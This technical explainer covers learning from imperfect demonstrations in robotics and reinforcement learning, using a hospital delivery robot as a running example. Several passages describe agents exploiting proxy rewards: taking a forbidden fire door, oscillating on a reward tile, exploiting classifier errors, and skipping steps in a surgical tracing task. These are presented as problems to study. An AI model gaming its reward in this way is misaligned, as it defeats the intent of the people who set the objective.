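# Using Imperfect Human Demonstrations as Limits on Behavior Instead of Models to Copy

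## Demonstrations as targets and as limits

Learning from demonstrations is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns a task from recordings of someone else doing it. Each recording, called a demonstration, is a sequence of situations and the action the demonstrator took in each. Engineers usually train the agent to copy these actions. But people get tired, cut corners and break rules, and an agent that copies them faithfully copies these faults too. Some researchers therefore treat flawed demonstrations as rough evidence of where reasonable behavior lies. They keep the agent in that region or start its search there, and use a separate signal to pick the best behavior inside it.

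### Basic concepts

Most of the definitions below use a made-up example. A delivery robot in a hospital keeps finding a trolley parked in its corridor. It can wait for someone to move it, squeeze past, or go through a fire door. For a month, a porter steers the robot by remote control, waiting 70 percent of the time, squeezing past 30 percent of the time, and never using the fire door.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. At the trolley, the porter's policy is to wait with probability 0.7, squeeze past with probability 0.3 and never take the fire door. A reward is a number that the agent receives after acting. Suppose the robot gets 1 for waiting, 2 for squeezing past and 3 for taking the fire door, because the hospital's score counts only delivery time. That score is a proxy reward, which means it approximates what the hospital wants,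 and it leaves out the fire alarm. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to raise its expected total reward over a whole run. Without restrictions, it would produce a robot that always takes the fire door.

Behavior cloning needs no reward. The learner adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible (by minimizing their average negative log probability). With enough recordings of the porter, the cloned policy also settles at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

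To measure how far a new policy has moved from the porter's, researchers often use the KL divergence. For each action, take the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then average these logarithms using the new probabilities:

KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new(a) · ln[new(a) / old(a)]

A robot that waits half the time and squeezes past half the time is 0.09 nats from the porter, and one that always squeezes past is 1.20 nats away. A robot that takes the fire door even occasionally is infinitely far away, because the porter's probability for that action is zero.

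A base model is a language model trained to predict text, mostly written by people, before any reinforcement learning. This training is behavior cloning on a very large scale, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next word or piece of a word. After "To soothe a burn, apply", a base model would probably give some weight to "butter", since plenty of people have written that. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* that such a model mimics a whole group of people, with their various abilities and biases, rather than any one person.

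### What copying inherits

A perfect copy of the porter waits seven times in ten, whether or not waiting makes sense. Real demonstrations have many such flaws. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), which covers robot models that turn images and instructions into movement, reports that operators are tired or inattentive and that recording devices are imprecise and lag. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) concludes that even perfect imitation of such data can perform badly, because the learner reproduces the demonstrator's actions rather than their intentions.

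The copy is also never perfect, and its errors build on one another. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, which leaves the cloned policy facing a scene that no demonstration covered, so the robot's next action is likely to be worse. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, by Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), a form of behavior cloning trained on mediocre play scored below the average demonstration in all eight Atari games tested.

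*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) also proves, for an idealized case with unlimited data, that a copy cannot earn more than the best demonstrator. Suppose k demonstrators face the same situations and contribute equally. The policy that best predicts their pooled data is the average of their policies. Expected reward is linear in a policy's action probabilities, so the copy earns the average of the demonstrators' rewards, which cannot exceed the highest of them. In the corridor, the clone earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3, the same as the porter.

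The proof assumes that the copy acts with the probabilities it learned. If it always takes the most probable action instead, the result is something like a majority vote among its demonstrators, and errors that differ from person to person cancel out. Zhang and colleagues trained a chess model only on games by players rated up to 1000, and with this kind of selection it played at about 1500. A model trained on players up to 1500 showed no such gain, which fits their finding that the method requires varied data. Abreu and colleagues got over 80 percent accuracy from a model trained on 100 simulated experts who each knew only 20 percent of the facts, but those experts made their errors independently. A majority vote does not correct mistakes that people share. Always taking the porter's most common action means always waiting, which earns 1 and is worse than plain copying.

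One common remedy for imperfect demonstrations is to score each one for quality and discard or down-weight the poor ones, although *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) reports that scorers based only on actions miss the structural defects that degrade a policy. The other is ranking-based extrapolation, which Brown and colleagues introduced for complex tasks with T-REX. This method takes demonstrations ranked from worst to best, learns a reward that gives the better of any two the higher total, and then trains an agent on that reward. The agent beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight Atari games.

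Both remedies depend on telling better demonstrations from worse ones. The scoring model in *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) estimated demonstrators' expertise almost exactly when it ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. When every demonstrator was poor, at 0.05 to 0.15, the error on most tasks was around 0.1, as large as the expertise being estimated, though a later training stage fixed most of the resulting mislabels. The ranking method T-REX scored zero on the game Hero, where the best demonstration scored 13,235 points. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) proves that a ranking-based reward can stay wrong by a fixed amount on data from which the paper's own method recovers the right rewards. That method instead requires a declared upper bound on how far each demonstrator falls short.

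### The limit reading

*Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (Li, Hutter and Krause, 2025) distinguishes two uses of a reward built from demonstrations. It can be the whole objective, so that the agent reproduces the recorded behavior as closely as possible, or it can bias the learning while a task reward dominates. Using demonstrations as a limit takes the second use further, because they only define the region where the agent should stay, and another signal determines what is best within it. *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance* (Jing, Ma and colleagues, 2019) bases its method on the assumption that the best policy lies in a region around the imperfect demonstrator, whose actions are good in general but not exactly right.

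Written out, with D for some measure of distance between policies, the contrast is short:

- Target: minimize D(agent, demonstrator).
- Limit: maximize expected reward, subject to D(agent, demonstrator) ≤ d.

The tolerance d is the largest departure from the demonstrations that the method permits. Within that limit, the agent gains nothing by staying closer to the demonstrator.

| What training requires | Resulting behavior at the trolley | Expected reward |
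|---|---|---|
| Copy the porter | Wait 70%, squeeze past 30% | 1.3 |
| Best reward within 0.09 nats of the porter | Wait 50%, squeeze past 50% | 1.5 |
| Best reward using only actions the porter took | Always squeeze past | 2 |
| Best reward, no limit | Always take the fire door | 3 |

In the two middle rows, the agent outperforms the porter without setting off the alarm. The third row uses a support constraint, which lets the agent choose any action in the demonstrator's repertoire, with no limit on how often.

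Many systems compromise between target and limit by subtracting from the reward a penalty proportional to the distance from the demonstrator. The penalty always pulls the system toward the demonstrator's behavior. When the distance is the KL divergence, the solution has a simple form, which *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) takes as a starting point for training robots. The demonstrator's probability for each action is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with how much better than average the action is, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Any action to which the demonstrator gives probability zero therefore still has probability zero.

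Amin and colleagues note that cloned policies can at best perform as well as their data. Their system trains first on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations and then on reward, which more than doubled the rate of work and roughly halved failures on some of the hardest tasks. The system also learned from human corrections, so the gain does not come from the reward alone.

### Limits on states, actions and whole policies

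A limit on states restricts where the agent may be. The hospital might let the robot drive in any way as long as it stays in corridors that the porter used. When the purpose is safety, the allowed region is a safe set, which contains the states from which the agent can continue without violating a constraint. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a strict definition, in which a state is feasible if at least one policy starting there satisfies the constraint at every future step. A robot rolling toward the stairs too fast to stop in time is outside the set even before it falls.

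A limit on actions restricts what the agent may do in a given state. It is tighter than a limit on states in one respect, since it rules out a new action even when that action leads to a familiar state. *State-Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hepburn, Jin and Montana, 2024) drops the action limit for this reason and confines the agent only to states in the data, which makes it easier to join the good part of one trajectory to the good part of another. An action limit is looser in another respect, because it checks one step at a time, and a series of ordinary actions can lead to a state no demonstrator reached. Reversing twenty times in a row may be abnormal, for example, even though reversing a little is normal. In a state no demonstrator reached, there are no recorded actions to compare with, so the limit is only the learned model's extrapolation.

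A limit on the whole policy bounds its overall distance from the demonstrator's policy, usually as an average over states. Averages are easier to compute. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) began with the KL divergence at the worst state and replaced it with the average because handling every state separately was impractical. But a large departure in a rare situation has little effect on the average. With a thousand equally common states, an average limit of 0.005 nats allows a departure of 5 nats in one of them, which is enough for the agent to always take an action that the demonstrator took one time in a hundred.

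### Three purposes

Limits of these kinds serve three quite different purposes, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

Much of the work on action limits aims to make value estimates reliable. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try actions out. It has to estimate the long-run reward even of actions missing from the data, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the central danger of the setting. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, so it tends to choose actions it has overestimated, and it gets no new experience to correct the error. Restricting it to recorded actions avoids the problem.

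Another purpose is preventing harm. In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) want an agent to avoid unsafe states even while it is learning. They keep it close to a policy that they assume stays in a safe set, though that policy can be far from optimal.

The last purpose is faster search. When reward is rare, an agent acting at random may never find any. Jing and colleagues rewarded a simulated two-legged walker only after it had covered some distance. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm ended with a score of about 1.5, while a single mediocre demonstration scored 1,844. An agent that stays near the demonstration at first has something to improve on.

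A method built for one of these purposes may not serve another. A dangerous action can be common in the data, in which case its estimated value is reliable and a reliability limit doesn't exclude it. Lim and colleagues say that the constraints in the best-known offline methods "do not imply safety", because the dataset still contains unsafe states. Keswani and colleagues therefore start from a formulation that treats closeness to the data and a cap on safety costs as separate requirements, alongside the reward. Search limits fail as safety limits because they are meant to be loosened; Jing and colleagues widen theirs as training goes on. A strict safety limit can also hinder search, because the best policy may pass through states that the agent is not allowed to enter.

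### Two kinds of imperfection

Demonstrations are imperfect in skill when they are safe but inefficient, clumsy or too few. They are imperfect in safety when they contain harmful or forbidden behavior. Papers on "imperfect demonstrations" mostly concern the first kind. Jing and colleagues, for example, call demonstrations imperfect when their quality is low, because of noise or an immature expert, or when there are too few of them. They formally define an imperfect expert as one whose policy has not reached the highest expected reward, which covers harm only where the reward counts it.

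Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, study "non-preferred" trajectories, which earn high reward but violate constraints, like those of a driver who runs red lights and arrives early. They observe that offline imitation methods implicitly assume that demonstrations are safe. The usual remedies for imperfect demonstrations, such as ranking them by reward, can make matters worse, because a ranking by travel time puts this driver first.

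Limits on behavior handle one of the two kinds much better than the other. If the porter is merely slow, the record already contains the better action, and the reward is only needed to pick it out. But suppose the porter used the fire door once in every hundred encounters with the trolley. A support constraint allows that action and the proxy reward scores it higher than the alternatives, so the trained robot uses the fire door every time. A tolerance of 0.09 nats does much better, but the highest-scoring policy within it still uses the door about 3.5 percent of the time, more than three times the porter's rate.

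The problem is easy to miss in a small dataset. If the engineers had only ten recordings of this porter, there would be about a 90 percent chance that none showed the fire door. They could ignore any action that appears in fewer than, say, 2 percent of recordings. That would rule out the fire door again, but also every good action the porter took as rarely.

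## Keeping an agent near states that demonstrators reached safely

A safe set can come directly from recorded demonstrations. If the porter drove the delivery robot from the pharmacy to a ward without incident, a robot at any point on that route should be able to finish the trip by doing what the porter did. Safe-set methods pool the states from such trips and let the agent look for better routes, as long as it can always get back to one of those states.

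### How the set grows

Most versions repeat the same five steps:

1. Collect demonstrations that reached the goal without breaking a rule, and pool all the states they visited.
2. Fit a model that estimates whether a new state belongs with the pooled ones. It can be a density model, which measures how closely recorded states surround a point, or a classifier, which learns to separate states on successful runs from other states.
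3. Plan a few steps ahead, and discard every plan that does not end inside the set.
4. Take the first action of the best remaining plan, then plan again.
5. If the run reaches the goal safely, add its states to the pool.

Only the last state of each plan has to be in the set. Before that, the agent may pass through states outside it, which is how it finds shortcuts. Suppose the porter took 12 steps to cross a lobby by following the walls, and the robot plans four steps ahead. By cutting across the middle, the robot can reach in four steps a spot that the porter reached after seven. The porter needed five more steps from there, so the new route takes nine. Once the robot has driven this route, the spots it crossed in the middle of the lobby are also in the set, and later plans can end there.

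Slow demonstrations do little harm in this scheme because the agent uses the demonstrated states as places to return to and chooses its own path between them.

### A baseline that takes over

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) presents an early version of this idea, without planning. Its algorithm, PI-SRL, starts from a baseline controller that is safe but far from optimal, and stores states together with the baseline's actions. A new state counts as known if it is close enough to a stored one. In known states, the agent takes the stored action plus a little random noise, to look for better actions. In unknown states, the baseline takes over until the agent returns to a known state. The algorithm updates its memory only from runs that score nearly as well as the best so far, and removes rarely used states when the memory is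 full.

In a simulated parking task, the baseline took the long way around an obstacle. Over 200 trials, the known region first moved closer to the obstacle, then spread to a shorter path on its other side, and finally covered only the shorter path. Without noise, the car never crashed, but it didn't improve either. The best-scoring noise level scored about 6.1 points per trial, compared with 4.75 for the baseline, but the car crashed an average of 78.8 times in 500 trials. Ten times that much noise caused more crashes and a lower score.

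The known region can also move away from danger. When García and Fernández had the agent balance a pole on a cart, they rewarded it for keeping the pole upright and the cart centered, so the region shrank toward the middle. The agent failed 126 times in the first 4,000 trials and 117 times in the next 8,000. In both tasks, the reward determined which way the region moved.

Another experiment shows that a known region depends closely on the conditions in which it was recorded. García and Fernández tripled the random error in the car's steering and turned exploration off. The car then hit the wall repeatedly while using the same stored actions that had been safe before.

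PI-SRL treats unfamiliar states as risky and familiar ones as safe. This assumes that experts avoid failures and rarely go near them, so a state unlike any in the expert's recordings is more likely to be close to a failure (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018). In their method, *EnsembleDAgger*, an expert supervises a learner. Several neural networks trained on the same task each output an action for the learner, and strong disagreement among them marks a state as unfamiliar. The expert takes over in unfamiliar states, and also when the learner's action differs too much from the expert's.

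The assumption that familiar states are safe is reasonable for a porter who keeps well away from the stairs, but not for one who habitually passes within a few centimeters of them, because that porter's familiar states include dangerous ones.

### Planning a way back

PI-SRL discovers that a state is unknown only after entering it. Model predictive control can check in advance, because the controller simulates possible action sequences, carries out the first action of the best one, and then repeats the calculation. Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework*, combined it with a safe set for tasks that always start from the same state:

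- Safe set: every state visited in an earlier run that reached the goal.
- Planner: choose the next N actions to minimize their cost plus Q(final state), subject to the final state being in the safe set and every state on the way obeying the constraints.

Q is the lowest cost any earlier run incurred in finishing from a given state. The planner uses it to compare places where it could rejoin the old routes.

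Rosolia and Borrelli prove that the planner always has a valid plan. At the start of a run, it can use the first N steps of an earlier successful run. After the agent takes the first action of any valid plan, the other N − 1 actions still lead to a state in the safe set. Some earlier run contains an action that leads from that state to another state in the set. Adding that action to the end gives a new valid plan, so the same argument applies at every step. They also show that no run does worse than the one before it on the objective that the planner minimizes.

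The first run can be very poor. For a race car, Rosolia and Borrelli suggest following the track at very low speed. But the proof assumes that the planner's model matches the real system exactly, and it covers only the recorded states, not the space between them. *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems* (2019), by the same researchers, extends the safe set to the convex hull of the recorded states, which includes every point on a straight line between any two of them. Its proof assumes that the system is linear. The extension could fail badly in the hospital lobby, because if the porter passed a pillar on the left one day and on the right the next, the convex hull would include the pillar.

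### SAVED: learning the model as well

Robots rarely come with an exact model. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)*, therefore learn one, using five neural networks that predict the next state and how uncertain it is. They also learn an estimate of the remaining cost, because the agent's only feedback is whether it has reached the goal. Two conditions limit the planner, which looks H steps ahead:

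- ρ_α(x_{t+H}) > 0, meaning that the plan ends within a distance α of a recorded safe state.
- P(x_t, …, x_{t+H} all allowed) ≥ β, meaning that the whole plan obeys the constraints with at least probability β.

The distance α is the tolerance. SAVED checks both conditions by simulating each action sequence several times with the learned model. It rejects the sequence if any simulation ends outside the safe set, or if too many break a constraint.

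Engineers supply SAVED's constraints as a function that marks each state as allowed or forbidden. SAVED does not infer from the demonstrations that a wall is off limits; inferring rules from what demonstrators avoid is a separate problem.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared SAVED with behavior cloning, with two reinforcement learning algorithms that started from the same demonstrations, and with a similar planner that lacked the safe set and the learned cost estimate. In four simulated navigation tasks, three of them with obstacles, SAVED never broke a constraint. It also succeeded more often than every reinforcement learning baseline given the same feedback, and those baselines never completed a task in their first 100 attempts. Removing only the safe set lowered SAVED's success rate considerably. Behavior cloning sometimes succeeded more often than SAVED, but it never improved on the demonstrations.

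The results on two simulated robot arms were more mixed. SAVED learned fastest on both, although the safe set made no difference on the simpler one. Given 10,000 attempts, the two reinforcement learning algorithms generally found better final policies than SAVED did.

The hardest test was tying a surgical knot with a real da Vinci robot. The 100 scripted demonstrations averaged 34 steps, and the constraint kept the arm within a 1 cm tube around them. SAVED succeeded in over 75 percent of its first 50 attempts, which took about an hour, while the baselines succeeded in under 5 percent. After training, it tied the knot in all 20 trials, averaging 21.9 steps. It occasionally broke the constraint during training. The researchers had set β to 0.8, which allows a plan even if a fifth of its simulations leave the tube.

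In another task on the same robot, the arm had to trace a figure 8, whose path crosses itself in the middle. SAVED found a shortcut to the goal, because at the crossing the arm can switch from an early part of the path to a late one without leaving familiar states. The researchers had to split the figure into two separate tasks. A safe set restricts which states the agent visits, but not their order, so it cannot by itself stop the agent from skipping a step.

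SAVED's performance depends heavily on α. The agent could hardly explore and sometimes made no progress when α was too small, and it explored unsafe regions early in training when α was too large. The quality of the demonstrations mattered much less. On one navigation task, SAVED learned from demonstrations with five times the cost of its final controller, and 20 of them were enough for consistent success.

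### LS3: safe sets from camera images

Distances between states are much less useful when each state is a camera image. *LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) compresses every image into 32 numbers and trains a classifier on these to recognize states from successful runs.

A simple classifier has a problem with runs that begin well and fail later, because it learns to reject their early states too. LS3 therefore trains it toward a target that depends on the next state:

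f(s_t) = max[1 if s_t was on a successful run, otherwise 0; γ · f(s_{t+1})]

A state that leads into the safe set gets partial credit, reduced by the factor γ.

LS3 also learns to recognize constraint violations, so it needs examples of them. For the navigation task, Wilcox and colleagues recorded 50 successful runs and 50 that headed straight for the obstacle. In the hospital, someone would have to cause collisions with the trolley deliberately, either in reality or in a simulator.

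The table gives the percentage of training runs that succeeded, followed by the percentage that broke a constraint. "RL from demonstrations" copies the demonstrations and then explores freely, with a penalty for violations. The method in the last column adds a learned recovery policy meant to steer the agent away from violations.

| Task | LS3 | LS3 without the safe set | RL from demonstrations | RL with recovery policy |
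|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 98.8 / 0.5 | 81.8 / 1.9 | 0 / 0.6 | 0 / 0.1 |
| Reaching | 87.0 / 10.2 | 73.6 / 24.7 | 50.2 / 14.6 | 47.3 / 14.2 |
| Pushing blocks | 64.8 / 10.7 | 36.6 / 12.2 | 42.5 / 3.3 | 46.6 / 5.4 |

LS3 succeeded most often on every task, but on the pushing task it broke constraints two to three times as often as the agents in the last two columns. Wilcox and colleagues explain that those agents failed more often and so spent less time near places where they could break constraints. Comparing LS3 with and without its safe set is fairer, and the safety benefit in that comparison varies by task. On the reaching task, the safe set cut violations by more than half. On the pushing task, it raised the success rate from 37 to 65 percent, but the drop in violations was within the margin of error.

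LS3 weakens this limit when it matters most. If no plan ends inside the safe set, the planner lowers the classifier score it requires by a fifth and searches again. On most tasks the required score starts at 0.8, so after three reductions it is about 0.41.

The planner can also be drawn to any state that the classifier mistakenly scores highly, because it considers at least a thousand action sequences at a time and keeps those that meet the required score. When the researchers set that score too high on the pushing task, the agent performed worse because it exploited local peaks in the safe-set estimate.

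### When the set closes around the agent

A safe set can also shrink until the agent stops moving. Quessy, Richardson and East (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, trained a planner much like LS3 on three navigation tasks with varying numbers of demonstrations. With fewer than 125 demonstrations, the agent earned no reward on the simplest task, steering around a block. A second task, with a narrow passage, needed at least 50. On the third, where the agent controlled its acceleration instead of its velocity, no number they tried was enough.

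The cause is a feedback loop. With few demonstrations, the agent often fails to reach the goal. Its failed runs enter the training data, and the classifier learns to label the states in those runs as unsafe. The safe set shrinks, so the agent explores less and reaches the goal even less often. Quessy and colleagues report that after only 50 demonstrations the safe set was effectively empty and the agent stayed at its starting position. The caption of their map of the set refers instead to 50 rounds of training updates, which fits better with a set that shrinks over time.

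The remedy, optimistic forgetting, deletes the most recent batch of 25 runs from the training data if those runs had too low a return. The failures then no longer count against the states that led to them, so the safe set still extends toward the goal. With this change, the agent needed only 25 demonstrations to learn the simplest task, and it learned the third task from 125.

Quessy and colleagues report returns but not constraint violations, so the rule's effect on safety is unknown. There is reason to expect it to reduce safety, because runs that end in collisions also have low returns, and the rule can delete them along with runs that were merely clumsy. The original demonstrations of violations give some protection, but they cannot cover hazards that the agent discovers only later. A safer variant might delete failed runs from the classifier's data but keep every collision in the data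 for the model that predicts violations.

More varied data also helped the safe set grow. Quessy and colleagues had an agent generate its own demonstrations without hand-written controllers. The agent learned more slowly from these at first, but after 50 training runs its safe set was larger than the one built from the controllers' uniform routes.

### What the guarantees assume

SAVED allows inefficient demonstrations, but they must obey the constraints. If the porter once went through the fire door and still reached the ward, and the engineers forgot to forbid the door, the run counts as a success. That one recording is enough, because SAVED accepts any state within α of even one recorded state. A run may also succeed by luck. If a porter crosses the ambulance bay without looking and arrives unharmed, SAVED adds the bay to the safe set.

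The agent must also be able to predict whether it can get back. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) makes this an explicit condition for enlarging a safe set. Its algorithm adds a state only if the state is itself safe, the agent can reach it safely from the current set, and the agent has a guaranteed route back to the original set that avoids unsafe states.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, return to the idea of a baseline that takes over, but replace the distance to stored states with a forecast of harm. Each action has to pass a test before the agent takes it:

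cost so far + γ^t · (estimated later cost if the safe policy takes over after this action) < d

The budget d is the total cost allowed in a run, and γ^t gives later costs less weight. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, with a penalty wherever the learned model is uncertain. If the action fails the test, the safe policy acts instead. The agent can therefore enter states that the safe policy would have avoided, as long as that policy could still take over in time. In experiments, including some on real hardware, the method was safer and performed better than competing methods.

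Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode, though an individual run can still exceed it. The proof assumes that the safe policy meets the budget under every model consistent with the initial data, and that the true system lies within the model's stated uncertainty. A policy learned from the porter could serve as the safe policy only if the porter drove safely.

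If a classifier labels unfamiliar states as safe, the agent has no reason to turn back or call for help when it reaches them. Even when an agent does call for help, the fallback may be inadequate. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), an agent practiced reaching different goals while a separately trained safety policy prevented most mistakes. The remaining failures came mainly from regions where the safety policy had too little training.

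## Inferring unstated rules from what demonstrators avoid

Engineers give a planner like SAVED a list of forbidden states, but the list leaves out many rules. For example, the porter stays away from the fire door, but nobody wrote that rule down for the robot. Constraint inference tries to recover such rules from what demonstrators do and avoid. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that most tasks have the form "do this while not doing these other things". The first half is often easy to write as a reward, and they want to learn the second half.

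### Missed opportunities

If the porter is trying to be quick but never takes the faster route through the fire door, the door is probably off limits.

Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DEMONSTRATE*, apply this reasoning to a robot arm that moves objects on a table. They first learn what a movement costs from demonstrations in which the unsafe region does not affect the best path. Then they collect demonstrations that have to go around the region, and work out where it is:

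1. Simulate random control inputs.
2. Keep every simulated trajectory that costs less than the demonstration, and label it unsafe.
3. Find a region that no demonstration enters and that every trajectory labeled unsafe enters at least once.

The second step makes sense only if the demonstration was close to the best safe option, because then any better path must have broken a rule. Suppose the shortest safe path around a cube is 40 cm, but a person guides the arm along 50 cm. The method labels every simulated path between those lengths as unsafe, including the safe ones. The third step then either stretches the unsafe region to cover those safe paths or fails to find a region.

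Rickenbach and colleagues assume near-optimal demonstrations and did not test their method with worse ones. They used a simulated controller to generate 20 demonstrations for each of 90 short movements, because they would have needed more demonstrations if the quality were lower. The finished system stacked cubes in 88 percent of 50 attempts and wiped a pan in 94 percent. NARRATE, the system it builds on, succeeded in 92 percent of attempts at stacking and 62 percent at wiping. Between 0 and 10 percent of the new system's attempts ended in collisions, depending on the task. These rates depend on the whole system, including a language model that plans the steps, so they are weak evidence of how well the inferred constraints work on their own.

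### Choosing the likeliest rule

Several rules can explain the same missed opportunity. Perhaps the fire door is off limits, or perhaps the whole corridor behind it is. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank the candidates by how probable each one makes the demonstrations. They model the demonstrator as someone who usually, but not always, picks runs with high reward:

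P(run) = exp(β · reward of the run) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(β · reward) over all the runs that the rules allow, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β describes how reliably the demonstrator pursues reward. When β is zero, every allowed run is equally likely. A new rule removes runs from Z, which makes each remaining run more probable. The best rule therefore removes as much probability as possible without ruling out anything a demonstrator did.

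With the trolley rewards of 1, 2 and 3, β = 1 and no rules, the model gives the porter a 9 percent chance of waiting, a 24 percent chance of squeezing past and a 67 percent chance of using the door. Ruling out the door makes each of the porter's recorded choices about three times as probable. After ten recordings without the door, the data are about 57,000 times as probable with the rule as without it.

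If any combination of rules is allowed, this calculation always favors the strictest one, which forbids everything the demonstrators did not do. The inferred rules would then amount to a support constraint, and the reward would add nothing. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one simple rule at a time, such as a single forbidden state, action or feature, and stopping when the next rule barely improves the match between the model's predictions and the recorded runs. They prove that, at every stage, the chosen rules remove at least 63 percent of the probability that the best set of equally many rules could remove.

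Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on recordings of 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They had learned the volunteers' ordinary preferences from walks across the same floor when it was empty. The algorithm found the middle of the obstacle but also wrongly marked three places as forbidden. A stricter stopping condition leads to fewer false rules but causes the algorithm to miss more real ones. In a simulated grid, more demonstrations also led to fewer false rules, but the algorithm missed a ban on one diagonal move. That move led away from the goal, so no one would have made it even if it were allowed. The missing rule could matter if the agent later gets a task in which the forbidden move is useful.

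### Learning rules with a neural network

Checking candidate rules one by one is impractical when states are continuous, as they are for most robots. Anwar and colleagues replace the list of rules with a neural network that scores every state-action pair from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed). Their method, inverse constrained reinforcement learning, alternates between training an agent to earn as much reward as possible under the current scores and lowering the scores of pairs that appear in the agent's behavior but not in the demonstrations. A penalty on low scores keeps the network from forbidding too much.

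This penalty and the known reward both narrow down the answer. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same behavior. If the reward were unknown, we couldn't tell whether the porter avoids fire doors because of a rule or out of dislike. Methods in this family therefore usually take the reward as given and look for the smallest set of rules that fits the behavior.

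One of Anwar and colleagues' experiments shows that inferred rules can make up for a bad proxy reward. An agent was supposed to drive laps around a track and earned 3 points whenever it drove onto a marked tile. Without rules, it moved back and forth on one tile and scored more than the expert, who drove laps. The agent matched the expert's performance once it had to follow the inferred rules.

The inferred rules also transferred to other robots. Anwar and colleagues learned rules from a simulated four-legged robot that had to stay out of part of its space, then applied them to a different robot and to a copy of the original with two legs disabled. Both reached expert-level performance. Rules from two simpler learning methods also prevented violations after the transfer, but the robots received less reward than they would have with no rules. The researchers suspect that the rules from these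 methods were too restrictive.

### The shortcut nobody noticed

Anwar and colleagues illustrate their method with a choice between two bridges. The lower one is quicker, but a lion is sitting on it, so the expert takes the upper one. An agent that knows only the reward for speed would take the lower bridge, but by watching the expert it can conclude that the lower bridge is dangerous, even if it knows nothing about lions.

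Suppose instead that there is no lion, and the expert takes the upper bridge because they never noticed the lower one. The recordings are the same, so they lead to the same conclusion. Similarly, a hospital porter who has not realized that the robot fits past the trolley always waits. The likelihood calculation first correctly rules out the fire door. It then rules out squeezing past the trolley, which makes each recording another 3.7 times as probable. This false rule has stronger support than the true one, and it removes the improvement that optimizing for reward was supposed to find.

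Choosing a lower β does not solve this. It makes mistakes more probable under the model, but the model still treats mistakes in different runs as independent. Even at β = 0, where the modeled porter chooses among the three actions at random, ten recordings of waiting would have a probability of only 1 in 59,049, so a rule forbidding the other two actions would still explain them far better. The model represents random clumsiness reasonably well, but when the porter has a consistent blind spot, more recordings of the same porter only strengthen the false rule.

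Stating a margin for the expert's error helps more. In *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) infer possible rewards rather than rules, assuming only that the expert comes within ε of the best possible reward. They then choose the policy whose worst result under any of those rewards is best. In their example, an expert takes a top route worth 100 under one possible reward and 70 under another, while a bottom route is worth 90 under both. With ε = 25, the expert's choice is consistent with either reward, so the agent takes the bottom route, which guarantees 90.

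The same kind of margin could help methods based on missed opportunities avoid inferring false rules, by treating a route as suspicious only if it beats the demonstration by more than ε. But choosing ε requires knowing how far short of optimal the demonstrator could fall. If ε is too small, the method will still infer false rules, and if it is too large, the method will miss real rules whose violation would save only a little time.

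### Combining behavior that is known to be safe

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces convex constraint learning, which assumes only that every demonstration is safe. The method doesn't try to explain why demonstrators avoid things. It works even when they pursue different goals, and without the learner being given those goals.

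The method describes each policy π by a list of features, f(π), which are average totals over a run, such as the number of collisions or the seconds spent speeding. (Later steps count for less in these totals.) It assumes that every rule is linear, meaning that a weighted sum of the features must not exceed some threshold:

w · f(π) ≤ c

Suppose policies A and B both obey this rule, and a robot tosses a coin before each run to choose between them. Its average features lie halfway between theirs, so its weighted sum does too:

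w · [½ f(A) + ½ f(B)] = ½ w · f(A) + ½ w · f(B) ≤ c

The same holds for any other proportions and any number of policies and linear rules. Together, the mixtures form the convex hull of the demonstrations, and every policy whose features lie in it is safe. The pillar in the lobby is not a problem here, because the features describe whole policies. If one feature counts collisions and no demonstration had any, every policy in the hull also averages zero collisions.

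A robot at a blind corner might warn people by beeping or by flashing a light. One porter only beeps, for 2 seconds, giving features of (2, 0). Another only flashes the light, for 2 seconds, giving (0, 2). A robot that does each for 1 second, at (1, 1), is halfway between them and therefore safe.

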